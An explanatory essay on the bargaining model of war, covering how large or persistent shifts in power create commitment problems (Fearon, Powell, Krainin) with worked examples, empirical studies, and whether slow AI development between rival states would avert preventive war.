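# When do small shifts in power allow rivals to renegotiate peacefully? The assumptions behind the bargaining result, and whether they hold for AI

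## Why does a coming change in power make rivals fight rather than bargain?

The bargaining model of war is a family of mathematical models in political science that treat war as a failed negotiation. Two rivals want to divide something of value, either can use force, and the analyst works out when they will settle or fight. The best-known result is that large, fast changes in the rivals' relative power can make war a rational choice, while small ones leave them room to keep revising their deal.

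### The puzzle of war

War kills people, destroys property and costs money, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of territory or influence the war would end in. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) treats as its central question why states that weigh these losses still fail to reach such an agreement. Fearon set aside two familiar answers, that leaders are irrational and that the people who order wars don't suffer the losses. He thought both were important in practice, but he wanted to know whether rational leaders who would suffer the losses could still end up fighting.

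Several standard explanations of war don't explain why rivals fight rather than bargain. Political scientists often point to anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could enforce agreements. Anarchy explains why nothing stops a state from attacking, but not why two states would fight to reach a division they could have negotiated while losing less. Expecting to gain more from war than it loses doesn't explain why a state fights either, since a deal could give it the same gain without the loss.

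Fearon illustrates the point with two people who can share $100 if they agree on a split. Alternatively, they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them ($50 on average, minus $20), so neither will accept less than $30. Any split that gives each person between $31 and $69 is better for both than fighting.

The same arithmetic works for states. Suppose two states are dividing benefits (territory, income, influence) worth 1 in total. The rising state, whose chance of winning a war is growing, would win today with probability *p* = 1/3. The declining state would win today with probability 2/3. War destroys a fraction *d* = 0.2 of the benefits, and the winner takes what remains. A state's war value is what it can expect to get by fighting now, so it is also the least the state will accept in peace. This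 value is 1/3 × 0.8, or about 0.27, for the rising state and 2/3 × 0.8, or about 0.53, for the declining state.

The two war values add up to 0.8, while peace leaves the full 1 to divide. The difference of 0.2 is the bargaining surplus, the part of the benefits that war would destroy. Any share for the rising state between about 0.27 and 0.47 therefore leaves both sides better off than war. The rising state would rather fight than accept less, and the declining state would rather fight than concede more. This bargaining range is as wide as the surplus, so it exists whenever war would destroy any of the benefits.

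The initial location of the border does not matter much. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes, shows that at most one of the two sides can prefer war to the existing division. If one does, the other can concede enough to satisfy it and still do better than by fighting, so the border moves peacefully. Even a state certain to lose a war keeps some leverage. If the rising state were certain to win (*p* = 1), its war value would be 0.8, because its losses from fighting would still equal a fifth of the prize, and the declining state could demand up to 0.2.

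In *War as a Commitment Problem*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2006) asks why states fail to reach a deal if a range of deals better than war always exists. He calls this the "inefficiency puzzle".

### Two ways for bargaining to fail

Fearon gives two main reasons why rivals fight rather than bargain. The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and has reason to bluff about them. The second is a commitment problem. Both sides prefer a deal to war, but the deal fails because one of them will later have the power and the incentive to break it.

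He also allowed for a third explanation, that some prizes cannot be divided, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. He doubted that this accounted for many wars, because states can pay each other or trade one issue against another. Powell went further and argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Two states could always draw lots for the throne, with the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the losses from fighting, but it would be hard to get the loser to accept the result.

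A coming change in power is mainly a commitment problem, because it can cause a war between two sides that agree on who is stronger now, who will be stronger later, and what a war would cost. Powell thinks this is why models based only on private information get some important cases wrong. In those models, states that knew everything about each other would never fight. Yet on his reading, British leaders in the late 1930s grew more willing to fight Hitler as they became surer of what he wanted. Powell does not deny that there was clearly uncertainty in those years, but he claims that removing it would not have prevented the war.

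### Putting a value on the future

A commitment problem can arise only if someone can later break a promise, so the model divides time into periods. Each period runs from one chance to revise the terms to the next. Suppose for now that the two states meet once a year and that the benefits are worth 1 every year, like the rent on a property they share.

A state values a benefit next year a little less than the same benefit today. The discount factor, δ, is the fraction of a benefit's value that remains when it is delayed by a year. If δ = 0.96, a promise of $100 in a year is worth $96 now, so the state discounts the future by about 4% a year. A patient state has a δ close to 1. At δ = 0.96, a benefit of 1 every year forever, starting now, is worth 25 today.

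In this setting, a war is a single gamble whose winner collects all the benefits from then on, less the fifth that the fighting destroys.

| | Chance of winning now | Average value per year | Value of the whole stream today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising state's war value | 1/3 | 0.27 | 6.7 |
| Declining state's war value | 2/3 | 0.53 | 13.3 |
| Bargaining surplus | – | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| All benefits | – | 1.00 | 25.0 |

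The surplus is now worth five full years of benefits, so a failure to agree looks even stranger than it did in the one-off case.

### Why the declining state attacks

Suppose both sides know that next year the rising state's probability of winning a war will jump from 1/3 to 0.9 and stay there. Today, both would prefer a deal that gave the rising state 0.4 every year to fighting now. The rising state would get 0.4 instead of the 0.27 it could expect from fighting, and the declining state would get 0.6 instead of 0.53.

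By the second year, the rising state can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from a war, so it has no reason to keep accepting 0.4. Slantchev stresses that this problem arises even if its leaders made the original promise sincerely, because their incentives will have changed, both sides can foresee this, and no court can enforce the old terms.

From next year on, the declining state can count on at most 0.28 a year. The rising state can try to compensate for this in advance, but it can hand over at most 1 this year, which is everything. The best peace the declining state can count on is therefore worth 1 now plus 0.28 in each later year, or about 7.7 in today's terms. Fighting now is worth 13.3, so the declining state attacks, even though both sides can see a deal that would be worth more to each of them than war.

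This is preventive war, which a declining state starts to avoid bargaining later from a weaker position. In Fearon's account, the state fights to avoid the peace terms it would later have to accept, not the future attack that people commonly suppose it fears. In the example, the rival would never attack. War would still be costly next year, so the declining state would give way, and the two would live in peace on terms of 0.72 and 0.28. Even a sincere assurance that the rival has no plans to attack would therefore not remove the motive for war.

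Fearon's example is the Gulf War, which followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. If Iraq had also conquered Saudi Arabia, it would have controlled enough oil to drive a much harder bargain with the United States, which depended on oil, even though it would not have invaded the United States. Fearon reads the war as an effort to keep Iraq from gaining that bargaining power.

He also notices that the declining state can't make a believable promise either. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms, the rising state would gain nothing by asking for more, and the declining state would have no reason to attack today. But both sides know that when next year comes, the declining state will prefer giving way to fighting.

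The same logic helps explain the outbreak of the First World War, which also had other causes. In 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing military power. A stronger Russia could have hurt them without attacking anyone, by pressing harder in the Balkans, where its interests clashed with those of Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Austria-Hungary would have had to put up with it. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in exchange for being left alone while it grew, but Fearon thinks such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fear of Russia's growth made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon does not claim that it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

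### The popular version, and why it matters for AI

In the example, the rising state's probability of winning increases by 57 percentage points between one meeting and the next. Slantchev's lecture explains why a slower shift should not lead to war. If the two sides can meet *n* times while power is shifting, each meeting has to account for only one *n*th of the shift. With enough meetings, each step is so small that the two sides can adjust the terms a little and neither has a reason to fight. That is why scholars usually say that commitment problems arise from shifts that are both large and rapid. How large a step can be before it becomes a problem depends on the bargaining surplus.

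If the shift in power is spread over ten annual meetings, each step is under six points. After the first step, the rising state's war value would be about 0.31, which leaves up to 0.69 a year for the declining state, well above the 0.53 it could get by fighting. But the declining state can foresee all ten steps, so comparing its options only one step ahead does not establish that the danger has gone, even though the popular version of the argument relies on that comparison alone.

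Whether the popular version is right matters for advanced AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, recall that writers since Thucydides have seen uneven growth between states as a cause of war. They distinguish two paths to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. It might develop slowly, giving states and societies time to adapt, or it might arrive in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems and one state gains a decisive lead very quickly. If the popular version is right, the slow path is safe from preventive war, because the United States and China could revise their agreements step by step as the balance of power shifted. If it is wrong, slow development is less reassuring than it seems.

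People who have applied these ideas to AI disagree about how worried to be. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, uses both of Fearon's explanations to argue that there is a significant risk of war before any state has built superintelligence, and attributes more of that risk to commitment problems. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* puts the probability of war low in absolute terms. It examines artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most mental work, and finds an attack relatively more likely when a state wants to preserve its monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent a rival from gaining one. The declining state can therefore be the technological leader, if it is about to lose its lead.

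In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon himself argues that AGI is unlikely to bring a "discontinuous leap" in military advantage over a state that can still destroy some of its attacker's cities with nuclear weapons. If so, each side's chance of winning a war between nuclear powers might change little, however fast the technology advances.

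The popular version takes a good deal for granted:

- Which side makes the offers, and so which side pockets the bargaining surplus, does not change the outcome.
- A shift that is small in each period stays harmless however many periods it lasts.
- The rivals can revise their terms as often as the shift requires, and revising them more often makes war less likely.
- Both sides discount the future at the same steady rate.
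- The rising state can hand over enough today to make up for what it will take later.
- The benefits on the table do not themselves decide who would win the next war.
- Both sides know the current balance of power, how it will change and what a war would cost.
- Negotiating, checking compliance and staying armed cost nothing.

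## How large must a shift be before no deal can hold?

How large a shift must be to make war unavoidable depends on who will keep the bargaining surplus once power has shifted. After the jump from 1/3 to 0.9 in the earlier example, war is worth 0.72 a year to the rising state and 0.08 to the declining state, which leaves a surplus of 0.20. The declining state gets 0.28 a year if it keeps the surplus, as that example assumed, but only 0.08 if the rising state takes it. This jump is so large that the declining state attacks in both cases, but if the jump were smaller, it might attack only if the rising state would take the surplus.

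Modellers usually decide who keeps the surplus by letting one side make take-it-or-leave-it offers. That side offers the other just enough to stop it from fighting and keeps the rest. Fearon lets the rising state make the offers, while in Powell's best-known versions of the model the declining state makes them. In the example, this choice changes the answer by a factor of more than ten.

### When the rising state makes the offers

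In Fearon's model, the rising state announces a division of the benefits at the start of each period, and the declining state can only accept it or go to war. The winner of a war gets everything from then on. The rising state would win with probability p₁ in the first period and with the higher probability p₂ in every later one. War reduces the declining state's payoff by a one-off amount, c.

It is easiest to start with the second period, after which nothing changes any more. If the declining state fought then, it would win everything with probability 1 − p₂ and pay c. Everything is worth 1/(1 − δ), so fighting is worth (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c, which is the same as receiving 1 − p₂ − c(1 − δ) in every period. The rising state leaves its rival exactly that much and takes the remainder for itself:

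x₂ = p₂ + c(1 − δ)

The rising state's share therefore equals its chance of winning a war, plus an extra amount it can demand because its rival wants to avoid the losses from fighting.

In the first period, the best the rising state can do for its rival is to hand over all of that period's benefits, which are worth 1. Peace is then worth 1 + δ(1 − x₂)/(1 − δ) to the declining state. Fighting at once is worth (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c. The declining state attacks if fighting is worth more:

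(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c > 1 + δ(1 − x₂)/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ, putting in the value of x₂ and cancelling gives Fearon's condition for war:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Fearon's rough translation is that the declining state attacks if it expects to lose too much power relative to its costs of war. A small loss can be enough. At δ = 0.96, (1 − δ)² is only 0.0016, so even if a war cost the declining state ten full years of benefits, a rise of about three percentage points in its rival's chance of winning would make it attack.

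The cost of war deters the declining state so little because keeping the peace only delays that cost by a year. The declining state saves c this year, but from next year on the rising state offers it terms that are worse by the same amount, which it accepts to avoid a war.

The example uses a different kind of cost, since war there destroys a fifth of all benefits rather than a fixed sum, but the steps are the same. After the shift, the rising state leaves its rival with (1 − p₂)(1 − d) a year. The declining state attacks if

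(1 − p₁)(1 − d) > (1 − δ) + δ(1 − p₂)(1 − d)

With the example's numbers, this condition becomes 0.533 > 0.04 + 0.768 × (1 − p₂), which holds once p₂ exceeds 0.358. The rising state starts at 0.333, so a rise of about 2.4 percentage points in one year is enough to cause a war.

A two-point rise is just small enough for a peaceful deal. The declining state will lose 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 a year from next year on. A benefit of 1 a year starting next year is worth 24 today, so these losses are worth about 0.38 today. To prevent a war, the rising state has to give the declining state 0.92 this year, which covers the 0.53 that the declining state could get by fighting plus the 0.38 in losses. The rising state keeps 0.08 this year and takes 0.48 next year. With a three-point rise, it would have to give up 1.11 this year, which is more than the 1 available.

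With two points of growth, peace is worth 11.7 to the rising state in today's terms, which is the full 25 minus the 13.3 that its rival insists on. With three points, the rising state gets a war worth 6.7. It would do far better to give up the extra point of growth, if its rival could rely on it to do so. Fearon noticed this incentive and thought it might explain the old diplomatic practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make matching gains.

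### When the declining state makes the offers

Powell presents his 2006 version of the model as following Fearon's, but he lets the declining state make the offers. From the second period on, the declining state offers its rival p₂(1 − d), which is exactly the rival's war value, and keeps everything else. In the first period it can again get no more than 1. It therefore attacks if

(1 − p₁)(1 − d)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ[1 − p₂(1 − d)]/(1 − δ)

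Let Δ be the rise in the rising state's chance of winning, so that p₂ = p₁ + Δ. Multiplying by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives

δΔ(1 − d) > d + (1 − δ)p₁(1 − d)

In the example, this condition becomes 0.768 × Δ > 0.211, so Δ has to be above 0.274. The rising state's chance of winning would have to jump by about 27 points in a year, from 33% to 61%.

If both states are very patient, δ is close to 1, the last term nearly disappears, and the condition becomes

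Δ(1 − d) > d

The left side is the extra share of the benefits that the rising state could expect to win by fighting after the shift. The right side is the share that war would destroy. With d = 0.2, the threshold for very patient states is 25 points.

Powell had reached a similar result in his 1999 book *In the Shadow of Power*. In that game too, the declining state makes the offers, and the rising state can accept, fight, or refuse and keep what it already holds. War costs each side a fixed amount per period instead of a fraction of the benefits. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) restates the conclusion that, if the states are patient enough, bargaining is sure to fail when the shift in power in one period is larger than the two sides' combined costs of fighting. If power shifts in a single jump and the states are patient, war in Powell's game also requires a shift at least that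 large.

In the example, the two sides' costs add up to 0.2 a year, so the 1999 threshold would be 20 points. This is lower than 25 because, with fixed costs, each extra point of winning probability is worth a full point of the benefits. If war instead destroys a fifth of everything, each extra point is worth only 0.8 of a point.

### Why the two answers are so far apart

Both calculations assume that the rising state hands over everything it can in the first year. They differ in what the declining state expects afterwards.

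For each point of Δ, the declining state loses 0.008 a year from next year on, or 0.192 in today's terms. The rising state can compensate it by handing over all of this year's benefits, which gives the declining state 0.47 more than its war value of 0.53 a year. Any part of the surplus that the declining state will keep in later years also counts as compensation. The whole of that later surplus is 0.2 a year, or 4.8 in today's terms.

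| | Rising state takes the later surplus | The two split it evenly | Declining state keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra benefits this year | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Value today of its share of the later surplus | 0 | 2.40 | 4.80 |
| Total compensation | 0.47 | 2.87 | 5.27 |
| Largest shift this can cover | 2.4 points | 14.9 points | 27.4 points |

A rising state that will later take the whole surplus therefore has much less to promise its rival now. All the later surplus together is worth more than ten times as much today as anything extra the state can concede this year, but the state can't offer any of it, because both sides know the state will keep it. If the state could bind itself to leave that surplus to its rival, it could safely gain 27 points in a year. The right to set the terms later is part of the commitment problem, and a rising state might be better off without that right.

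The way the model treats the cost of war matters much less. In Fearon's version, fixing the declining state's cost at 3.3 years of benefits, its expected loss in the example, lowers the threshold from 2.4 points to 1.9. Powell criticised fixed one-off costs when discussing another of Fearon's models, because they become a negligible part of the total as the states grow more patient. But using a fractional cost does not solve the problem here. As long as the rising state takes the later surplus, it can offer the declining state only one period's benefits, which are also negligible for very patient states.

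### A test that works for any bargaining procedure

In the 2004 article, Powell looked for a condition that would rule out every peaceful equilibrium, regardless of who makes the offers. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own.) Many games have both wasteful equilibria and peaceful ones that everyone would prefer, which makes it hard to explain why anybody would end up in a wasteful one. A condition that rules out every peaceful equilibrium avoids this problem because it leaves no peaceful alternative to explain away.

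If the two sides keep the peace this year, the rising state can still choose to fight next year, so from then on it must receive at least its war value at that time. The declining state can therefore get at most all of this year's benefits, plus what remains of later benefits after the rising state receives its war value. If the declining state can get more than that by fighting now, it will fight. This holds regardless of who makes the first offer or how the two sides bargain within each year.

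Let B be the value today of all present and future benefits, and let R and D be the total war values of the rising and declining states, again in the money of the period in question. The declining state fights if

D(now) > 1 + δ[B − R(next year)]

All the benefits together are worth this year's 1 plus the discounted value of the same stream starting next year, so B = 1 + δB. The condition can then be written as

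D(now) + δR(next year) > B

The declining state can enforce one claim by fighting now, and the rising state can enforce another by fighting next year. When the rising state's chance of winning jumps to 0.9, these claims are worth 13.3 and 17.3 in today's terms. They add up to 30.6, but there is only 25 to divide, so no deal can satisfy both.

Subtracting R(now) and D(now) from both sides gives the form that scholars usually quote:

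δR(next year) − R(now) > B − [R(now) + D(now)]

The left side is the shift in power, measured by how much the rising state's war value grows in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus. No peaceful deal can hold if the shift exceeds the surplus. In the example, the surplus is 5 and the condition is 19.2 × p₂ − 6.7 > 5, so the threshold is again p₂ = 0.608, a shift of 27 points.

This matches the case in which the declining state makes the offers, because that procedure gives the declining state everything its rival can't secure by force, and therefore the strongest possible reason to keep the peace. If the declining state would still rather fight, no other bargaining procedure can prevent war.

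If power is not shifting, next year's war value is the same as today's, so discounting it makes the left side of the condition slightly negative. The surplus can't be negative, so the condition never holds. This fits the standard game theory result that players who repeat the same game forever can always sustain an efficient outcome if they are patient enough.

### The same problem without two states

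Powell found the same mechanism in models of conflicts that have little to do with rising powers. In Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's model of coups, the poor are in government, and during an economic crisis the rich would lose little by overthrowing them. The poor would like to buy off the rich with low taxes, but even a period without any taxes may not be enough. The rich know that when the crisis ends, their threat will disappear and taxes will go back up, so they stage a coup during the crisis.

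Fearon's model of long civil wars works in much the same way. A government that is temporarily weak offers rebels more control over their region, but it will probably be strong again in the next period and go back on the offer, so the rebels fight while it is still weak. In Rui de Figueiredo's model, which involves no violence, a party that rarely wins elections uses its turn in office to make its policies hard to repeal, even though this makes them work less well, because its opponents will soon return to power and would otherwise undo them.

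A test that uses only what each side can secure for itself could easily miss many conflicts. Powell therefore compared it with the exact conditions for conflict in these three models and in his own 1999 model, and found little or no difference. He did not include Fearon's 1995 model, where the difference is large. In the example, the test detects the danger only when the shift reaches 27 points, but war starts at 2.4.

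The 2006 article also applies the test to surprise attacks. Suppose that striking first raises a state's chance of winning by f, and being struck first lowers it by f. A state that stays at the negotiating table gives its rival the chance to strike first, so the decision to bargain itself shifts power by 2f. If the rising state's share of the benefits is x, neither side will attack only if

x ≥ (p + f)(1 − d) and 1 − x ≥ (1 − p + f)(1 − d)

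Adding the two together shows that no such x exists if 2f(1 − d) > d. In the example, the gap between striking first and being struck first would have to be more than 25 points. The rising state would have to win more than 46% of the time if it struck first and less than 21% of the time if it was struck first. No division works in this case, so it makes no difference who proposes one.

Fearon had derived a similar condition, but he doubted that it had caused many wars by itself. European leaders in July 1914 had extreme views about the advantage of striking first, but he found no sign that they thought one side would want to attack however the dispute was settled. He thought it more likely that smaller first-strike advantages narrow the range of workable deals and so make other causes of war more dangerous.

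### Between 2 and 27 points

Powell's condition is sufficient for war but not necessary. If a shift exceeds the surplus, war follows under any bargaining procedure. Otherwise, the condition doesn't rule out peace, though something else might.

A ten-point rise, from 33% to 43%, is far below Powell's threshold, but whether it leads to war depends on which state makes the offers. If the declining state makes them, peace is worth 16.7 to it and fighting 13.3, so it stays at peace. If the rising state makes them, peace is worth at most 11.9 to the declining state, so it attacks. The power shift, the cost of war and the two sides' patience are the same in both cases.

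In the example, rivals can negotiate their way through any shift below 2.4 points, provided the rising state can hand over enough in the first year. They can't do so if the shift is above 27.4 points, and between the two thresholds the outcome depends on how they will divide the surplus later. The one-period condition therefore doesn't show that rivals can negotiate their way through every shift smaller than the surplus.

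Powell has doubted that shifts are often large enough to meet his condition. In 1999 he suggested that differences in economic growth change the balance of military power too slowly to cause war in this way, though he also thought it extremely hard to find realistic numbers for such simple models. In a later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, he concedes that a shift larger than the whole surplus seems very large. He is suspicious partly because states choose how much to spend on arms. A state that suffers an economic shock can cut other spending to protect its military, so a large change in wealth need not produce a large change in power.

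These doubts are reasonable for a threshold of 27 points, but much weaker for one of 2.4. The same chapter considers the case where the state gaining power makes all the offers. War then follows if the declining state's value for war now exceeds its discounted value for war next period by more than one period's benefits. With the example's numbers, this again gives a threshold of 2.4 points. A state could decline that much in a year without any dramatic collapse, and extra arms spending would have to offset nearly all of a shift to keep it below the threshold.

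History offers some support for both procedures. In Fearon's 1914 example, the stronger Russia comes close to being a rising state that sets the terms. In Powell's account of the 1930s, Britain and France make the offers, conceding more and more in the hope of satisfying Germany.

Each model assumes an extreme bargaining procedure, though. A state that has just become much stronger probably wouldn't accept the bare minimum it could get by fighting, year after year. A declining state that can still inflict serious losses would probably get something for not fighting. An outcome between these extremes seems more likely, and an even split would put the threshold at about 15 points.

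All of these figures assume that power shifts once and then stays where it is. Krainin (2015) showed that relatively slow shifts can also cause a preventive war if they go on long enough.

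## Can a slow shift still lead to war?

The one-period condition compares today only with next year, so it can miss the danger in a long series of small shifts. Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, extended the comparison to any number of years. He also found that a war caused by such a series may come only after a delay.

### Adding up the steps

In the ten-year version of the shift from 33% to 90%, each step is just under six points. That is far below the 27 points that would make war certain if power changed only once, but the ten steps add up to 57 points.

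During ten years of peace, the most the rising state can give its rival is all of the benefits, which would be worth 8.38 today. After that, the declining state can count on at most 0.28 a year, as before, which is worth 4.65 today. Peace is therefore worth at most 13.03 to the declining state, while fighting now is worth 13.33. It attacks, and no bargaining procedure can prevent this. If the same shift took eleven years, a peaceful deal would just be possible.

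The general test follows the same steps. Let p be the rising state's chance of winning now and p′ its chance after T years. The declining state attacks if fighting now is worth more than T years of everything followed by whatever its rival can't take by force:

(1 − p)(1 − d) > (1 − δᵀ) + δᵀ[1 − p′(1 − d)]

Here both sides are yearly averages, so the common factor 1/(1 − δ) has dropped out. Rearranging gives

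δᵀp′(1 − d) − p(1 − d) > d

This inequality is Powell's one-period condition with T years in place of one. Krainin's multi-period condition is met if the inequality holds for at least one T, so it covers all of Powell's cases and some others.

If the rising state's chance of winning is multiplied by the same factor θ every year, p′ equals θᵀp, and dividing by p(1 − d) gives

(δθ)ᵀ > 1 + d/[p(1 − d)]

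With the example's numbers, the right side is 1.75. The longer the shift lasts, the less growth it takes each year to exceed this value.

| Length of the shift | Growth in p needed each year | Chance of winning at the end | Largest step in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 82% | 61% | 27 points |
| 2 years | 38% | 63% | 17 points |
| 5 years | 17% | 72% | 10 points |
| 12 years | 9% | 95% | 8 points |

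In the twelve-year case, the rival's chance of winning rises by only three percentage points in the first year. A declining state that looked just one year ahead would see no reason to fight, provided it expected to keep the later surplus, but if it looked twelve years ahead, it would see that its rival would be almost certain to win.

*When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (Kim and Morrow, 1992) argues that foresight should prevent a major war, because if both sides can see a shift coming, the declining state will grant the rising state's demands as that state grows, and grievances can't accumulate. This explains why the rising state has no need to attack, but the declining state can foresee the whole series of concessions and may prefer to fight before making the first one.

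### How slow is slow enough?

Slowing a shift down does help. The rise from 33% to 61% is just large enough to force a war if it happens in one year. Over ten years, the same rise is growth of about 6% a year, and the left side of the test is only 1.21, well below the threshold of 1.75. Even spreading the rise over two years would allow a peaceful deal.

If p grows by a factor smaller than 1/δ (less than about 4.2% a year in the example), δθ is below 1. Raising it to a higher power makes it smaller, so the test is never met and some peaceful bargain always exists, however long the shift lasts. The rising state's future threat grows, but discounting reduces its present value at least as fast.

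So a slow shift is safer because the losses lie further in the future, not because each step is small. Two states that hardly discounted the future could not avoid war over a total shift of much more than 25 points, even if it took decades. But at δ = 0.96, losses decades away count for little. Even if the rising state were certain to win a war fourteen years from now, that alone would not make its rival attack today.

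If the rising state gains the same number of points every year, it reaches the threshold by gaining about 5.1 points a year for thirteen years, which would take it from 33% to 99%. The threshold is therefore about five points a year when the shift lasts thirteen years, compared with 27 points when it happens in a single year.

These figures assume the bargaining procedure most favourable to peace, in which the declining state keeps the later surplus. If the rising state makes the offers, the length of the shift matters much less, because the declining state expects only its war value next year, whatever happens in later years, and so can judge each step separately. The rising state can then compensate it for a loss of up to about 2.4 points a year for as long as the shift lasts.

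The popular claim that small steps are harmless therefore holds in that case, but only if the steps are very small. A long shift at roughly 2.4 to 5 points a year leads to war under one procedure but not the other.

### A war that waits

Krainin also finds that a shift can make war unavoidable without making it immediate. Suppose both sides know that the rising state's chance of winning will stay at one in three for nine years and then jump to 0.9. The declining state will attack rather than let the jump happen, but neither side gains anything by fighting now. Their odds won't change before the jump, and until then they can divide all the benefits instead of the four-fifths that a war would leave. Together, they gain about a year and a half of benefits by waiting.

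If the balance is already moving, the declining state's war value falls while it waits. Once it knows that war is coming, all it can expect next year is its war value at that time, so it will wait only if this year's benefits can make up for the fall. This is the same comparison as when the rising state makes the offers, and it gives the same limit of about 2.4 points in the first year. A shift that starts slowly and then accelerates can therefore produce years of peaceful concessions followed by an attack. In the ten-year shift to 90%, the steps are too large from the start, so the declining state attacks at once.

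War can also be delayed in the ten-year shift to 61%, though not every bargaining procedure leads to war in that case. If the rising state makes the offers, it can compensate its rival for the first eight yearly steps. But p grows by 6% a year, so each step adds more percentage points than the last. The ninth is slightly more than one year's benefits can cover, so the declining state attacks just before it.

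*Persistent Fighting and Shifting Power* (Powell 2012) finds a related pattern in a model of how a state consolidates its power over rival factions. The factions fight when the balance of power is shifting rapidly and make deals when it is stable or shifting slowly. Fighting resumes if the shift speeds up again. In the model, a sufficiently slow consolidation can take place without any violence, and fighting early can reduce the total losses from fighting.

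War may come late in a power shift, which makes the historical record harder to interpret. Ten years of peace during a shift may mean that the two sides can adjust to it, or that the dangerous part hasn't started yet.

### How fast has power shifted in the past?

Krainin's result challenges Powell's 1999 suggestion that differences in economic growth are too small to shift military power fast enough to cause war. Powell found that the largest one-year shift among the great powers from 1816 to 1990 was 6.8%, and that few were above 5%. Krainin's analysis implies that it isn't enough for each year's shift to fall below a threshold of 20 or 25 points, because a declining state also cares about the shifts that will follow.

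Powell's 1999 game also has fixed costs of war and lets the rising state keep what it already holds, while Krainin's condition allows it to give up everything during the shift. Neither difference explains why slow shifts would be safer in Powell's game, because both make war more likely. If the two sides' fixed costs total 0.2 a year, a ten-year shift forces war once it takes the rising state to between 70% and 80%, depending on how they share those costs, instead of 88%. A rising state that keeps what it holds also has less to offer as compensation, which makes war more attractive to its rival.

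Krainin is right about the logic, but Powell's figures suggest that the example may have no historical precedent. If a 5% shift means five points on the chance of winning, the example needs thirteen years in a row with shifts slightly above five points, and few single years had a shift that large. This conclusion depends heavily on how much war destroys, though. If war destroyed a tenth of the benefits instead of a fifth, shifts of about 3.3 points a year for fourteen years would be enough to lead to war. And if the rising state sets the terms, a single shift of 6.8 points is already well over the limit.

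Nobody can observe the chance of winning a war that hasn't happened, so historical data on power rely on things like armies, industry and population. A country's share of these resources usually changes gradually, but its chance of winning could change much faster, for example if it acquires a new weapon or learns how to defeat its rival's war plan.

### Do states attack rivals they expect to grow?

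Data on past changes in power also leave out leaders' expectations about the future, which are what matter for preventive war. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) built a statistical model to forecast states' future power and used its forecasts to measure those expectations. When one state in a pair had a rising expected future chance of winning a war, the other became more likely to start a war against it.

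This supports the basic idea of preventive war more directly than a correlation between war and past growth would. But it doesn't identify a threshold, because the average risk could be higher either if states fight above a sharp limit or if the danger grows gradually. The forecasts are also only a substitute for what leaders believed. Some leaders surely misjudged their rivals, and we can't tell which ones from forecasts based on measurable resources.

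*Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (Fogg 2009), a student thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined whether the speed of a shift is related to the risk of war. Across more than 571,000 observations of nearly all pairs of states between 1821 and 2001, faster changes in relative power went with a higher probability of war. Fogg had recognised that slow shifts might also be dangerous, because they keep two states close to equal strength for longer and so give them more opportunities to fight.

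The thesis supports the ordinary view that speed matters. This is consistent with Krainin's condition, which implies that faster growth is always more dangerous for a shift of a given length. But a study that relates the rate of change to war can't show that slow shifts are safe. To test Krainin's claim, it would also have to measure how long each side expected the shift to continue. A three-point shift that both sides expect to end next year is very different from the first of twelve such yearly shifts, but the two look identical in that year's data.

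In a laboratory, researchers can change the size of a shift while holding everything else constant. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had people play a two-stage bargaining game. In each stage, the player with rising power made an offer, and the declining player accepted it or fought. Between the stages, the rising player's odds of winning a fight increased. Players fought fewer preventive wars when the shift was smaller or when the rising player could make a binding commitment.

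Both results fit Fearon's account. Communication and repeated interaction also made war less likely, although talk alone can't make a promise binding in Fearon's model. The experiment had only one shift, between two stages, so it provides little evidence about persistent shifts. Players who can solve a two-stage problem might not work out how much they would lose over twelve years of steady decline, and a declining state whose leaders don't look that far ahead would not start the war that Krainin's condition predicts.

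### Twelve power shifts

It's hard to learn from the large datasets why particular states went to war. *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* (Lee 2006) examines a much smaller set of cases, pairs of great powers between 1860 and 1945. It includes a pair only if the weaker state's GDP changed by at least 20% relative to the stronger state's over about a decade, and if military planners in the declining state regarded the rising one as their main enemy in a region. Twelve pairs qualified, and ten of them went to war.

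| War | Declining state attacked | Rising state attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1870 | France against Germany | – |
| 1904 | Japan against Russia | – |
| First World War | Germany against Russia; Austria against Russia | Germany against France; Germany against Britain |
| Second World War | Germany against the Soviet Union; Japan against the United States | Germany against France; Germany against Britain |

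The two peaceful cases were Britain's decline relative to the United States from 1860 to 1914 and Russia's decline relative to Germany from 1870 to 1890.

The ten cases of war are weaker evidence than Lee claims that power shifts create strong incentives to fight. They come from only four wars, and Germany was on one side in seven of the ten. Once the First World War had started, the pairs of rivals that fought in it were not independent tests. Lee also has no comparison group of great powers whose relative strength stayed the same, and the sample includes only rivals who already saw each other as threats. Such rivals might have fought often even without a shift.

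Lee chose the cases by the size of the shift, not by whether a war followed, which is an advantage in one respect. In many earlier case studies, researchers started from wars and looked for a power shift behind them, which biased them toward finding one.

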